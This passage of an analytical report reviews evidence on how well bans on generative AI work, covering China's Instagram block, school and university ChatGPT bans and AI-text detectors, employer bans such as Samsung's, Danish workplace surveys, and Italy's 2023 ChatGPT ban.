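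Many of these people seem to have found a way round the block the same day. An app called VPN Express rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. A VPN that opens Instagram also opens everything else the firewall blocks, and new Twitter accounts from China jumped by more than 600% on the day China blocked Instagram, even though it had blocked Twitter since 2009. Readers also opened blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about 160,000 more times than in the preceding week, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

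Instagram lost nearly half its daily users when it was blocked, but those who stayed had acquired a general tool for evading censorship, which weakened other blocks that had worked well for years. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes more people want to see it.

The Instagram block seems to explain the 2014 jump in Twitter use better than the protests do. A crisis can drive people to evade censorship without any new block, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) later found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*. But in 2014, Twitter use jumped on the day of the block, not when the protests began three days earlier, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, where people could still use Instagram freely. Most of the accounts that the new Twitter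 users first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes, which suggests that few had joined for the politics.

Access alone may have little effect. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), a field experiment in China, found that people given free access to the uncensored internet sought out politically sensitive information only after temporary encouragement. The Instagram users, by contrast, had a habit to keep up and looked for a VPN themselves.

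Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect, in which people who evade one block go on to visit other blocked sites, when a block is sudden, what it removes is hard to replace, and evasion is unlikely to be punished. The loss of ChatGPT in Italy in April 2023 was sudden, and users probably faced little risk of punishment for evading the block. It is less clear that ChatGPT was hard to replace, because other AI tools remained available. Nobody seems to have checked whether Italians who got a VPN for ChatGPT also used it to visit other blocked sites.

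### Casual and determined users

Before the Instagram block, the Great Firewall kept nearly everyone in mainland China off Twitter, even though VPNs were not very hard to get. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that about 0.026% of mainland internet users tweeted on a given day, compared with 1.7% in Hong Kong. The small amount of time and money needed to get a VPN was enough to deter people who had no strong reason to use Twitter.

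Ukraine's ban on the Russian social network VKontakte had a similar effect on people who were already in the habit of using it. The government blocked the site suddenly in May 2017, and Golovchenko, in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, found that activity fell even though the vast majority of users could legally and technically bypass the ban. The number of active users dropped to about a third of its earlier level, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019).

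The most likely reason for the difference from Instagram is that Ukrainians had a similar site to switch to. Newsweek reported that Facebook gained about 2.5 million Ukrainian accounts in the months after the ban. Golovchenko writes on The Journal of Politics Blog that a ban users can get round must meet three conditions to disrupt use: the forbidden site has a similar alternative, the ban makes the site slower to reach, and the site is already well known.

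A substitute can help or ruin a ban, depending on the ban's aim. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocks on sites offering pirated films and television in Britain. It compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users went to other pirate sites and to VPNs, and their use of legal services did not rise. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, piracy fell, and affected users' visits to paid legal streaming sites rose by 7% to 12%.

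The pirated films were still online after each round of blocking, and users could still reach them with a VPN. Danaher and colleagues attribute the different results to the trouble of finding and learning to use a new site. Many people already knew another pirate site after the 2012 block, but after the larger blocks they were more likely to have to search for one, and a legal subscription began to look like less work.

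A small obstacle therefore works on casual users when the ban also covers the substitutes the government wants to keep them from using, or when the government wants them to switch. The Italian regulator would have had no problem with users switching from ChatGPT to a rival chatbot, but the same switch would defeat the purpose of a school's ban on ChatGPT.

Blocks work less well against people who depend on a tool, who often account for a disproportionate share of its use. The Chinese users who stayed on Instagram after it was blocked had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left. If heavy chatbot users are also more likely to use a VPN, a ban that stops half the users will prevent less than half the use.

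The people who remain may also be the ones who most worry the government. Euromaidan Press reports that analysts working for NATO's strategic communications centre studied more than 300,000 Ukrainian VKontakte profiles and found that the remaining users had become more interconnected, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine. The ban may not have radicalised anyone, because the average would also have shifted if less political users had left for Facebook.

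## School and university bans: who complies and where the use goes

A school block stops students from using ChatGPT on school Chromebooks during lessons, but they may use their phones instead. The block usually doesn't affect homework done on a family computer.

### How much student use a school block covers

There seems to be no reliable figure for how much of students' chatbot use takes place on school devices or networks. School bans probably cover little of it, because so much of the use is homework. In *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) asked 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026 what share of their students used generative AI for particular tasks. Homework help came first, at 37%, followed by essay drafting and feedback, at 35%. When classes did use AI, it never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching, according to 88% of principals.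 Principals see little of what students do at home, so their homework figures are guesses, but they should have a fair idea of what happens in lessons.

Use of ChatGPT also followed the school calendar at a time when many districts had bans. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) finds that Google searches for "chatgpt" in 2023 and 2024 were more than 50% higher in term time than between mid-June and mid-August. The gap disappeared in 2025, probably because growth in personal use had reduced schoolwork's share of the total. Some of the term-time searches came from university students and from districts without a ban, so the data can't show how students in blocked districts behaved. But the bans clearly left much of the schoolwork use in place.

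In a national survey in February 2023, 51% of teachers said they had used ChatGPT, a higher share than among students, according to Axios' *Teachers and students warm up to ChatGPT* (2023).

### No study of the 2023 district blocks

Nobody seems to have published a study of how the 2023 district blocks affected students' chatbot use, cheating or attainment. Klein's *Does Your District Ban ChatGPT?* (2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 924 educators, in which 20% said their districts barred students but not teachers from such tools and another 7% said their districts barred both. That was enough variation for researchers, in principle, to compare those districts with the rest before and after the bans.

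The public data are too coarse to compare districts that blocked ChatGPT with districts that didn't. The study of search activity had data on visits to ChatGPT's website for only 15 states, and data on searches only by state and metropolitan area. New York's metropolitan area includes many other school districts with their own rules. The city's block also lasted less than a school year, while test scores were still recovering from the pandemic. The same study found no meaningful link between ChatGPT use and high-school test scores, so any effect of the blocks on scores may have been too small to detect even with finer data.

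Districts could have learned something from their filters, which can usually log blocked requests. But a fall in those requests could have meant either that students had given up or that they had switched to their phones.

### What students say they would do

The best evidence on compliance is what students at two universities say they would do. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025, and about 27% responded. Students rated how likely they would be to use AI in a class under four policies. The share who said they would be likely or extremely likely to use it was 52.5% under free use, 42.2% with no explicit policy, 40.9% if they had to cite their use, and 13.3% under a ban.

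Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, ran an experiment with 595 students at the Norwegian School of Economics. Each student read about an imaginary eight-week course on environmental policy in which the professor either explicitly allowed or explicitly forbade ChatGPT during coursework. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, separately for men and women, and then asked students how likely they were to use ChatGPT throughout the course.

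| Students | Likely to use AI if allowed | Likely to use AI if banned | Share of would-be users deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury, all | 52.5% | 13.3% | 75% |
| Norwegian School of Economics, men | 87.3% | 66.7% | 24% |
| Norwegian School of Economics, women | 82.8% | 45.6% | 45% |

The last column shows the fall in intended use under a ban as a share of intended use without one. For men and women combined, the ban deterred about a third of would-be users in Norway, compared with three quarters at Middlebury.

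The two surveys differ in ways that could explain much of this. Middlebury students rated all four policies in the same question, so they could see that it was about obeying rules and may have adjusted their answers to match. Contractor and Reyes call their comparison suggestive for this reason. Each Norwegian student saw only one version, so that experiment is the better guide to how a rule changes intentions. But the Norwegian school ranks at the 95th percentile of the country's degree programmes for AI use, and its students may be unusually reluctant to give the tools up.

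In Norway, the ban also opened a gap between men and women in intended use. When the professor allowed ChatGPT, men were 4.5 points more likely than women to intend to use it, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 21 points when the professor forbade it. Women with the highest admission grades largely gave up the tool, while men intended to use it regardless of their grades. The finding about grades is less certain because only 328 students reported theirs.

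Carvajal and colleagues also found that 64% of men and 50% of women disagreed that using ChatGPT to help with assignments is cheating. This may partly explain why men and women responded differently to the ban. At Middlebury, men were also substantially more likely than women to say they would use AI if it were banned.

### Why real compliance may be lower

Both surveys asked students to predict their behaviour in an imaginary class, without the pressure of a real deadline. In about a quarter of the written comments that Contractor and Reyes coded, students mentioned saving time, and some described turning to AI when work piled up or a deadline was close. A student who intends to follow a ban in September may not follow it in the last week of term. Some students may also be unwilling to tell their own college that they would break its rules.

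A hypothetical question about a student's own behaviour also leaves out pressure from other students. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 survey at Dartmouth College by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, in which 39.9% of undergraduates felt they had to use AI on out-of-class assignments because so many of their peers did.

Students also can't comply with a rule they don't understand, and 19% at Middlebury said the AI rules in their courses were unclear. The college has no overall policy, so departments and teachers set their own. For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 policy and guidance documents from 101 American universities. At 91 of the universities, at least one document prohibited students from generating any content with AI. 91 universities also had documents permitting AI for specified purposes, so at least 81 had both. These rules may apply to different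 courses, but students have to work out which one applies to each assignment.

Rules on AI can also conflict within a single school. Researchers at the University of Chicago interviewed 18 high-school students, mostly in the Midwest, and found that an English teacher might welcome ChatGPT for brainstorming while a maths teacher called the same thing cheating. Jake Chanenson, who led the study, criticised schools that advise students in one document to use AI for feedback while blocking every major platform. AI features in ordinary software will probably add to the confusion. Victor Lee, the Stanford education researcher, told Klein he expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" under district policies.

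Stated intentions could also understate compliance, because neither survey question mentioned a penalty. If teachers can catch violations, a student who would ignore an unenforced ban might obey it after a classmate failed a course for breaking it.

Supervision seems to matter a great deal to compliance. In a proctored experiment at Middlebury, described in Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some participants broke the rules in the first session, but in the second the proctors saw no violations and the participants reported none. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests that students working alone behave differently. It uses records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph.

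Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on the word problems fell by 31.3% in high school, 26.9% in college and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. The change disappeared when students were supervised, according to FutureEd, an education think tank. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured time rather than chatbot use, and some of these students may have been allowed to use AI. But it suggests that we can't infer much about what students do at home from whether a rule works in a supervised room.

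### What the cheating surveys can detect

In 2024, Lee, Pope and colleagues compared high school surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, the share of students who reported cheating had changed little, which suggests that ChatGPT had not turned many honest students into cheats.

That result is evidence against a sudden epidemic of cheating, but it can miss a change in method. A student who copied a friend's answers in 2022 and a chatbot's in 2023 counts as one cheater in each year. The share also doesn't measure how often each student cheats. It could therefore stay steady while the use of AI to cheat rose sharply, or while a ban only sent some students back to older methods.

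More recent figures depend on what students are asked. In a 2025 study cited by Contractor and Reyes, Reiter and colleagues used a survey method designed to make embarrassing admissions easier. They estimated that 16% of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so, while 69% had used it for some university task. On these figures, most students who use AI for their studies have not hidden it in graded work.

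In the 2026 Dartmouth survey, 17.0% of students said they often used AI to draft essays, but they believed 63.4% of their peers did. The two figures were much closer, at 66.4% and 72.3%, for using AI to explain difficult concepts, which few people would be ashamed of. Students may be hiding their own essay-drafting or overestimating everyone else's. Probably both are true to some extent, which would put the real figure between 17% and 63%.

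In Campos and Singleton's survey, about half of school principals reported at least one case of student misuse of AI, and nearly half said their school had taken no disciplinary action over it. These low numbers could mean that misuse is rare or that teachers can't prove it.

Cosyn and Kurd-Misto point out that surveys in which students report their own habits show little change since ChatGPT's release, but records of students' study time show a large change, which is a good reason not to rely on self-reports alone. None of these surveys compares students under a ban with similar students without one, so they can't show whether bans reduce cheating.

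### Enforcing a ban by detecting AI text

A university can't block a chatbot on a student's own laptop and home connection, so students who break a ban on AI in coursework usually face no technical barrier. The teacher sees only the finished essay and has to judge from the text whether a machine wrote it. Mehreen and colleagues found that the teachers they interviewed had no reliable way to check. Their paper also cites earlier research showing that AI-text detectors are inaccurate and have known biases.

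Published error rates depend heavily on the detector and the text. Bao and colleagues found that the commercial detector GPTZero missed most AI-assisted abstracts, and that their own classifier wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of older preprints. Both results concern scientific prose and early versions of ChatGPT. Many authors who declared using AI had probably used it only to polish their English, which is harder to detect than a wholly machine-written essay. The rates for a school essay in 2026 could therefore be quite different.

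Even a small rate of false alarms matters when most students are honest. Let *p* be the share of essays that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest essays that it wrongly flags. Then

**share of flagged essays that are honest = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]**

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. A detector that catches 25% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 25 essays written by AI and 18 written by students, so 42% of the accused students are innocent. If the detector instead catches 90% of the AI essays, the innocent share falls to 17%, but 18 students are still wrongly accused, and only a lower rate of false alarms would reduce that number.

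The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of essays. If each essay has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, a student who hands in 20 essays a year has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to do it again. Fewer students would then get a false alarm, but some of them would get several.

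Careful cheats can test their work before submitting it. One student told the University of Chicago researchers how to write an essay with ChatGPT, run it through a paraphrasing tool, put the result into an AI checker, and alter it further with the writing assistant Grammarly if the checker flagged it. Honest students have less reason to check their work in advance, though several in the study worried that a teacher would wrongly accuse them. One said a checker had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated.

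An accused student then has to prove that they did not use AI. Mehreen and colleagues cite research on students who had to gather old drafts and screen recordings to show that they had written their own work. They also found that a rule's wording affects how open students are about using AI. Rules that call passing off AI text as one's own "academic dishonesty" can lead students to hide even acceptable uses, while making students responsible for any errors in AI-generated content encourages them to be open. A harshly worded ban may therefore make it harder for teachers to find out what students are doing.

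Teachers can look for other evidence, such as a gap between unsupervised and supervised work. In a course at Brown University, the average score was 96 on a take-home midterm and 48.6 on a proctored final, and the instructor publicly concluded that most of the class had used AI. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) argues that the averages can't show whether this is true. The final may have been harder or the students more anxious, some students had left the course, and very high scores tend to be followed by lower ones anyway. Comparing each student's two scores supports firmer conclusions, according to the paper, but most teachers who suspect a single essay have no comparable evidence.

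A ban's effectiveness depends heavily on teachers' judgement and willingness to enforce it, but schools with bans seem to consult teachers less. In a poll by CDT (2024), an American technology policy group, 67% of teachers at schools that banned generative AI said the school had asked for their input on its rules for students, compared with 83% at schools that generally permitted it.

### Who loses from a ban, and who loses without one

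Some Middlebury students told Contractor and Reyes that blanket bans were unfair because they disadvantaged students who obey relative to those who use AI in secret. This objection is serious where teachers grade unsupervised work on a curve or use it to award scholarships. The Norwegian results suggest that the disadvantage would fall more on women, especially those with the best grades. Carvajal and colleagues also asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate hypothetical job candidates. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if they had generative AI skills, but men got no such benefit. A ban that women obey and men ignore could therefore also widen a gap in the labour market, if students mostly learn these skills through their coursework.

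The objection that a ban penalizes students who obey it assumes that AI benefits those who break it. If AI raises the rule-breakers' homework marks but leaves them knowing less, the students who comply will rank lower but learn more. At Middlebury, students with below-median grades used AI more intensively than the others, so a ban would change more of their work. Whether that hurts or protects them depends on what they were using AI for.

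Unrestricted use is also unfair, because better tools cost money. Among AI users, 11.4% at Middlebury paid for a service, compared with 29.7% at Harvard in a survey that Contractor and Reyes cite. In the Norwegian sample, 23.3% of men and 10.7% of women had a paid subscription. An unenforced ban does not remove this advantage, since students who ignore it can still pay for a better model.

A university can reduce the advantage by buying the same tool for everyone, as Harvard Business School did. It also has to tell students that they have it. Middlebury offered free access to Microsoft Copilot, but only 10% of the students surveyed knew about it.

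Among schoolchildren, a block on school devices takes the tool away from those who have no other computer, while classmates with a laptop and a knowledgeable parent carry on as before. Klein reported that Catherine Truitt, then North Carolina's superintendent of public instruction, made this argument for allowing AI in schools. Lifting a ban would not alone give the children without a computer a teacher who knows how to use the tool well. Campos and Singleton found that schools with more disadvantaged students had done somewhat less to support AI use through training, guidance and policies, and they consider this inequality more important than unequal access.

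A ban is most unfair to students who obey it when a school forbids AI in unsupervised work and then counts that work towards the grade. In a supervised exam, a ban can be enforced on nearly everyone, including students with paid subscriptions. A school that wants the benefits of a ban without putting obedient students at a disadvantage would probably do better to base grades on supervised classwork than to buy a stricter filter or another detector.

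## Employer bans and the move to unapproved tools

Employers can enforce a ban more easily than schools can because they own most of the computers their staff work on and can dismiss people who break the rules. But employees have a strong reason to use AI in secret if it helps them get through their work, and most carry a phone that the company doesn't control.

### The Samsung case

Samsung at first allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT to fix problems with source code, Kim reports. In the spring of 2023, its chip division found three cases in which engineers had uploaded sensitive information. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that one engineer pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared the contents of an entire meeting so that the chatbot would write the minutes.

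The ban that made headlines a few weeks later applied to a different part of the company, the phone and appliance division. It stopped staff there from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on company devices, and the memo warned that they could be dismissed for breaking the security rules. The chip division restricted its own staff separately.

Many accounts merge the two divisions. Gordon writes that "Samsung Electronics" banned the tools after an engineer's upload, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI software on company computers, gives a similar version as proof that unapproved use is dangerous. If Kim is right, the case is a poor example of that danger, because the engineers were using a tool the company allowed and the problem was what they typed into it. A ban would have prevented those uploads, but a clear rule about confidential material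 might have too.

Samsung promised to build its own tools for translating, summarising documents and writing software. Jo reports that 65% of respondents to a company survey in April 2023 thought using ChatGPT for work could create security risks, so the ban probably had some support among staff.

Samsung's phone and appliance division opened three outside chatbots to its staff on 12 June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding tool Codex would go to phone and appliance staff worldwide and to all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, which should include the chip engineers. Samsung's engineers can therefore use an OpenAI tool to debug their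 code again, now under a company contract.

### What replaced the other restrictions

JPMorgan Chase introduced an in-house version of ChatGPT in July 2024, about 17 months after reports first emerged that it had restricted ChatGPT. Apple's staff now use outside AI tools, but the company doesn't seem to have announced when it relaxed its rule. Amazon had not banned the tools and had only warned staff about confidential information.

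Some employers restricted ChatGPT but kept other AI tools. Goldman Sachs limited ChatGPT in 2023 while its developers continued to use generative AI to write and test code, according to Jo. Denmark's largest bank launched one of the country's first in-house chatbots, DanskeGPT, in March 2024.

### How a ban can hide AI use

After a ban, employees still have the same amount of work, and the tool is still as useful. An employee who has already used a chatbot to draft reports can open it on a personal phone or laptop, retype or photograph the material, and send the result back to the office. This hidden use may be worse for the company than open use. The employer's filters record nothing, the conversation stays in an account the employee keeps after leaving the job, and a consumer chatbot may use it as training data. The employee also has a reason to hide that AI wrote part of the report, so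 colleagues don't know to check it for the kinds of mistakes chatbots make.

Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. Five of the eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop rather than a company device to protect themselves. One, who sometimes supervised others, had ignored a few cases because the work seemed better.

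These interviews show how secret use happens, but not how common it is. The sample is tiny, and the participants had unusually strong reasons to break the rule. AI could describe a diagram or check a visual layout for them, which otherwise meant asking a sighted colleague. For them, a ban takes away something close to assistive technology, and Cha and colleagues recommend that employers allow AI as a disability accommodation. Some participants still complied. One, whose employer later approved certain models, said it had been hard to resist using them before then.

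### What surveys of unapproved use can tell us

The largest comparison of workplaces with different rules is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The study covered 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Its respondents included more than 32,000 workers. Among employees, 6% reported a ban on generative AI, 41% reported a policy or guidance on its use, 34% reported neither, and 19% didn't know.

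Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted breaking company rules with it, for example by uploading company information to public tools. Such behaviour was most common under a ban:

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Employees admitting such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Bans it | 67% |
| Guides its use | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG report concludes that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures don't support that conclusion, because they appear to cover only employees who use AI, which would leave anyone who gave up AI because of a ban out of the 67%. In a hypothetical example, 25 of 100 employees use AI at a company with a ban, and 75 of 100 at a company with guidance. At the survey's percentages, about 17 people would break the rules at the first company and 42 at the second. The company with the ban would have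 a higher rate of rule-breaking among AI users but less than half as many rule-breakers.

The comparison is also lopsided because a ban turns ordinary use into a violation. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email breaks the rules at a company with a ban but might not elsewhere. Where there is no AI policy, people can break only more general rules, such as those on confidentiality. Some employers may also have imposed a ban because their staff were already careless with AI.

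The same survey suggests that restrictions do stop some people. Of the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI at work, 14% (about 4% of all employees) said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed, while 58% said AI was not helpful or necessary for their job.

Many employees don't know their employer's rule on AI. In the Melbourne survey, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, 41 of the 65 people asked were not aware of any AI policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and only 6 said they knew it and followed it. In Denmark, half of employees had no clear expectations for how they should use AI, according to Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026). Much unapproved use is therefore probably not defiance, and a company could reduce some of it by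 telling people the rule.

Figures from companies that sell AI or security products need more caution. *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes a study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Microsoft sells a workplace chatbot, and bringing one's own tool is a breach only if the employer has a rule against it. The paper also quotes IBM's estimate that data breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. IBM sells security services, and organisations that don't know which AI tools their staff use may have weak security in other ways too.

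### The Danish evidence on employer policy

The best data on employer policy come from two surveys that economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ran with Statistics Denmark. The surveys covered 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful, including software developers, teachers, lawyers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard could link the answers to official records of each person's job and earnings, which let them compare people of similar age and experience in the same occupation.

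Humlum and Vestergaard's first survey, in late 2023, had about 18,000 complete responses. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024) reports that, among people who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not plan to use it for that task, 36% said their employer restricted its use and 42% said they needed training. Humlum and Vestergaard also told a random group of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do in their jobs. These workers became more optimistic about the tool but did not use it more over the next two weeks. Something other than ignorance of its benefits was holding them back, though the experiment can't show how much employers' rules contributed.

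By late 2024, bans had become rare. In the second survey, of about 25,000 workers, 43% said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and 6% said it prohibited them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that workers under a ban were about a third as likely as other workers to have ever used a chatbot for work. About 60% of all respondents had done so, which suggests around 20% of those under a ban had.

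If the ban caused the whole difference, it stopped about two thirds of the people who would otherwise have used a chatbot. An effect that large would be hard to reconcile with the idea that bans only make people hide their use. Actual use under the ban could be lower than 20%, since that figure may include people who used a chatbot before the ban or in an earlier job. It could also be higher, since some people may not admit to forbidden use even in a survey run with the national statistics office.

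Encouragement, by contrast, was associated with more use. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for work and 21% did so daily, compared with 47% and 8% elsewhere. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later version of the analysis, separates encouragement from other measures. Where the employer did not encourage use, provide a chatbot or offer training, 41% of workers had used one, compared with 57% where it only provided a chatbot, 76% where it only encouraged use, and 93% where it did all three. Providing a chatbot without encouraging staff to use it seems to have fairly little effect.

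None of these differences proves causation. A manager may encourage chatbots because half the office already uses them. Bans persist in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, where cautious employees might avoid public chatbots anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard compare people within occupations, and the results hold when they also account for the firm's size, age and productivity and for each worker's tasks. Firm characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms made quite different choices. But the researchers can't measure every relevant factor, such as how much a firm's clients worry about confidentiality, and they call this part of their analysis descriptive.

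### Men, women and employer rules

Women in the 2023 survey were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Among people who saw large time savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, women more often said they needed training, while men more often cited employer restrictions and confidentiality. This might suggest lifting bans would help men more than women.

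In the 2024 survey, the gap between men and women in ever having used a chatbot was 12 percentage points where employers did not encourage use and 5 points where they did. Among people who had taken employer-arranged training, it was 3.6 points. But encouragement alone may widen the gap in daily use, so some women may have tried a chatbot without making it a habit.

Under a ban, overall use was only a third as high, but the gender gap in percentage points was still about 80% of its usual size, so it was much larger relative to use. Suppose that 66% of men and 54% of women use chatbots where there is no ban. If a ban cut average use to 20% and left a gap of 10 points, 25% of men and 15% of women would still use them, a fall of 62% for men and 72% for women. Similarly, a ban deterred more women than men in the experiment at the Norwegian School of Economics, but the Danish pattern is only a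 correlation.

### When a ban makes sense

A ban is easiest to defend where a single leak could do great harm and AI saves little time. A leaked chip design or the leaked terms of a planned merger can't be made secret again, so a company may reasonably give up many small gains to avoid one such loss. A ban that stops most staff from pasting documents into a public chatbot may greatly reduce the risk even if a few carry on at home, but it will prevent fewer leaks if it deters only the careful employees.

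The Danish figures suggest that bans prevented only modest time savings in some of the occupations where they have lasted. Financial advisers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement estimated that they saved 2.2% of their working hours, and legal professionals 3.3%, compared with 6.8% for marketing staff. These self-reported estimates date from late 2024, and today's tools can do much more, so a ban now probably prevents larger savings in all these jobs. Evidence on the output lost when people suddenly lose access comes mainly from Italy.

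In spring 2023, a ban could also serve as a stopgap until a company could get a contract that protected its data. By default, OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. Gordon reported in May that OpenAI was still working on a business version, and that a private version from Microsoft might cost up to ten times as much as the ordinary one. An employer that waited a year for better terms was not necessarily overreacting. This argument for a ban weakens as such contracts become easier to get, and by 2024 JPMorgan and Denmark's largest bank both had their own tools.

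### What an approved tool changes

An approved tool first changes what the provider may do with the data. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would exclude business customers' conversations from training by default. The company's announcement about Samsung also lists controls over who can use the tool and how the data are protected. An employer with such controls can close the account of someone who leaves and, depending on the contract, may also be able to see what staff have shared. If Samsung's chip engineers had used a tool like this, their source code would still have reached OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI would have had no right to train on it.

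Data is still at risk when employees use the approved tool. Attackers can break into the provider's systems, and an employee can upload a file that a client's contract forbids sharing. A chatbot on the company's own servers avoids sending data to the provider, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that "in-house" tools were often thin layers on top of OpenAI's service.

Some staff also keep using their own accounts. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% must have used both. In Denmark, 36% of workers with a customised in-house chatbot used ChatGPT every week, compared with 24% of those without any in-house chatbot. The Danish figures may not show widespread evasion of the approved tool, because many of those in-house chatbots were versions of ChatGPT and respondents may have meant the approved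 one. Other staff have no real choice, such as one of Cha and colleagues' participants, who could not use the chatbot their company had built because it was inaccessible to blind users.

An approved tool can even increase the total risk if people use it much more. As an invented example, suppose that without any rule, staff would send 1,000 requests containing confidential material to public chatbots each month. A ban cuts this to 333. An approved tool raises the total to 2,000 requests, because staff now use AI openly, but 90% of them go through the company's account. If a request there is a tenth as risky as one to a public chatbot, the total risk is

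**200 + (1,800 × 0.1) = 380**

measured in public requests. That is far below the 1,000 with no rule but slightly above the 333 under the ban. If staff send only 5% of their requests to public tools, the total drops to 100 + (1,900 × 0.1) = 290, and the approved tool is safer than the ban as well as more useful.

So a company that wants to prevent leaks has to buy a secure tool and also persuade staff to give up their personal accounts. Choosing a tool as good as the public ones helps, which may be why Samsung let its phone and appliance staff choose among three. The company can also keep blocking public chatbots on its devices after the approved tool arrives. Staff then have much less reason to get round the block than they did when they had no approved alternative.

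## What Italy's four-week ban did to work and markets

Italy's four-week ban is the best-studied of the 2023 bans. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first estimate of its effect on programmers in April 2023, before the ban ended, and a very different one in June 2024. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers for longer and disagreed with both estimates.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the ban to study financial analysts and the stock market in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), later published as *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). Marketing researchers Gu and Spann, in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (2025), studied how the ban affected the number of reviews consumers write.

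| Study | Sample | Compared with | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 GitHub users | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Chance of releasing software on a given day | Down about 50%, for users with an employer or other organisation on their profile |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | 36,358 GitHub users | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | Chance of any output on a given day | No clear change overall; up about 10% at first among the less experienced |
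| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | France, Portugal | Sixteen weeks | Amount of coding; new programming languages used; knowledge sharing | Down 6.4%; down 8.4%; up 9.6% after access returned |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, working paper | 177 analysts covering 112 Italian firms | Analysts abroad covering the same firms | January to April 2023 | Chance of issuing a forecast in a month | Down 10.9 percentage points |
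| Same | 228 Italian firms | 228 similar firms in the EU and UK | January to April 2023 | Bid-ask spread | Up 2.8 percentage points |
| Same | 228 Italian firms | 228 similar firms in the EU and UK | The four weeks of the ban | Share prices of firms exposed to AI | Down about 9% |

### The 50% figure

The best-known finding about the ban is that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days. That figure covers only "releases", finished versions of a program that a developer packages for others to install. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that among users who listed an organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and users who listed no organisation showed no change on any measure.

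This drop was the only one of the sixteen estimated effects of the ban in the main results that was statistically significant at the 5% level. About one test in twenty would reach that level even if the ban had no effect, so the drop may have been due to chance.

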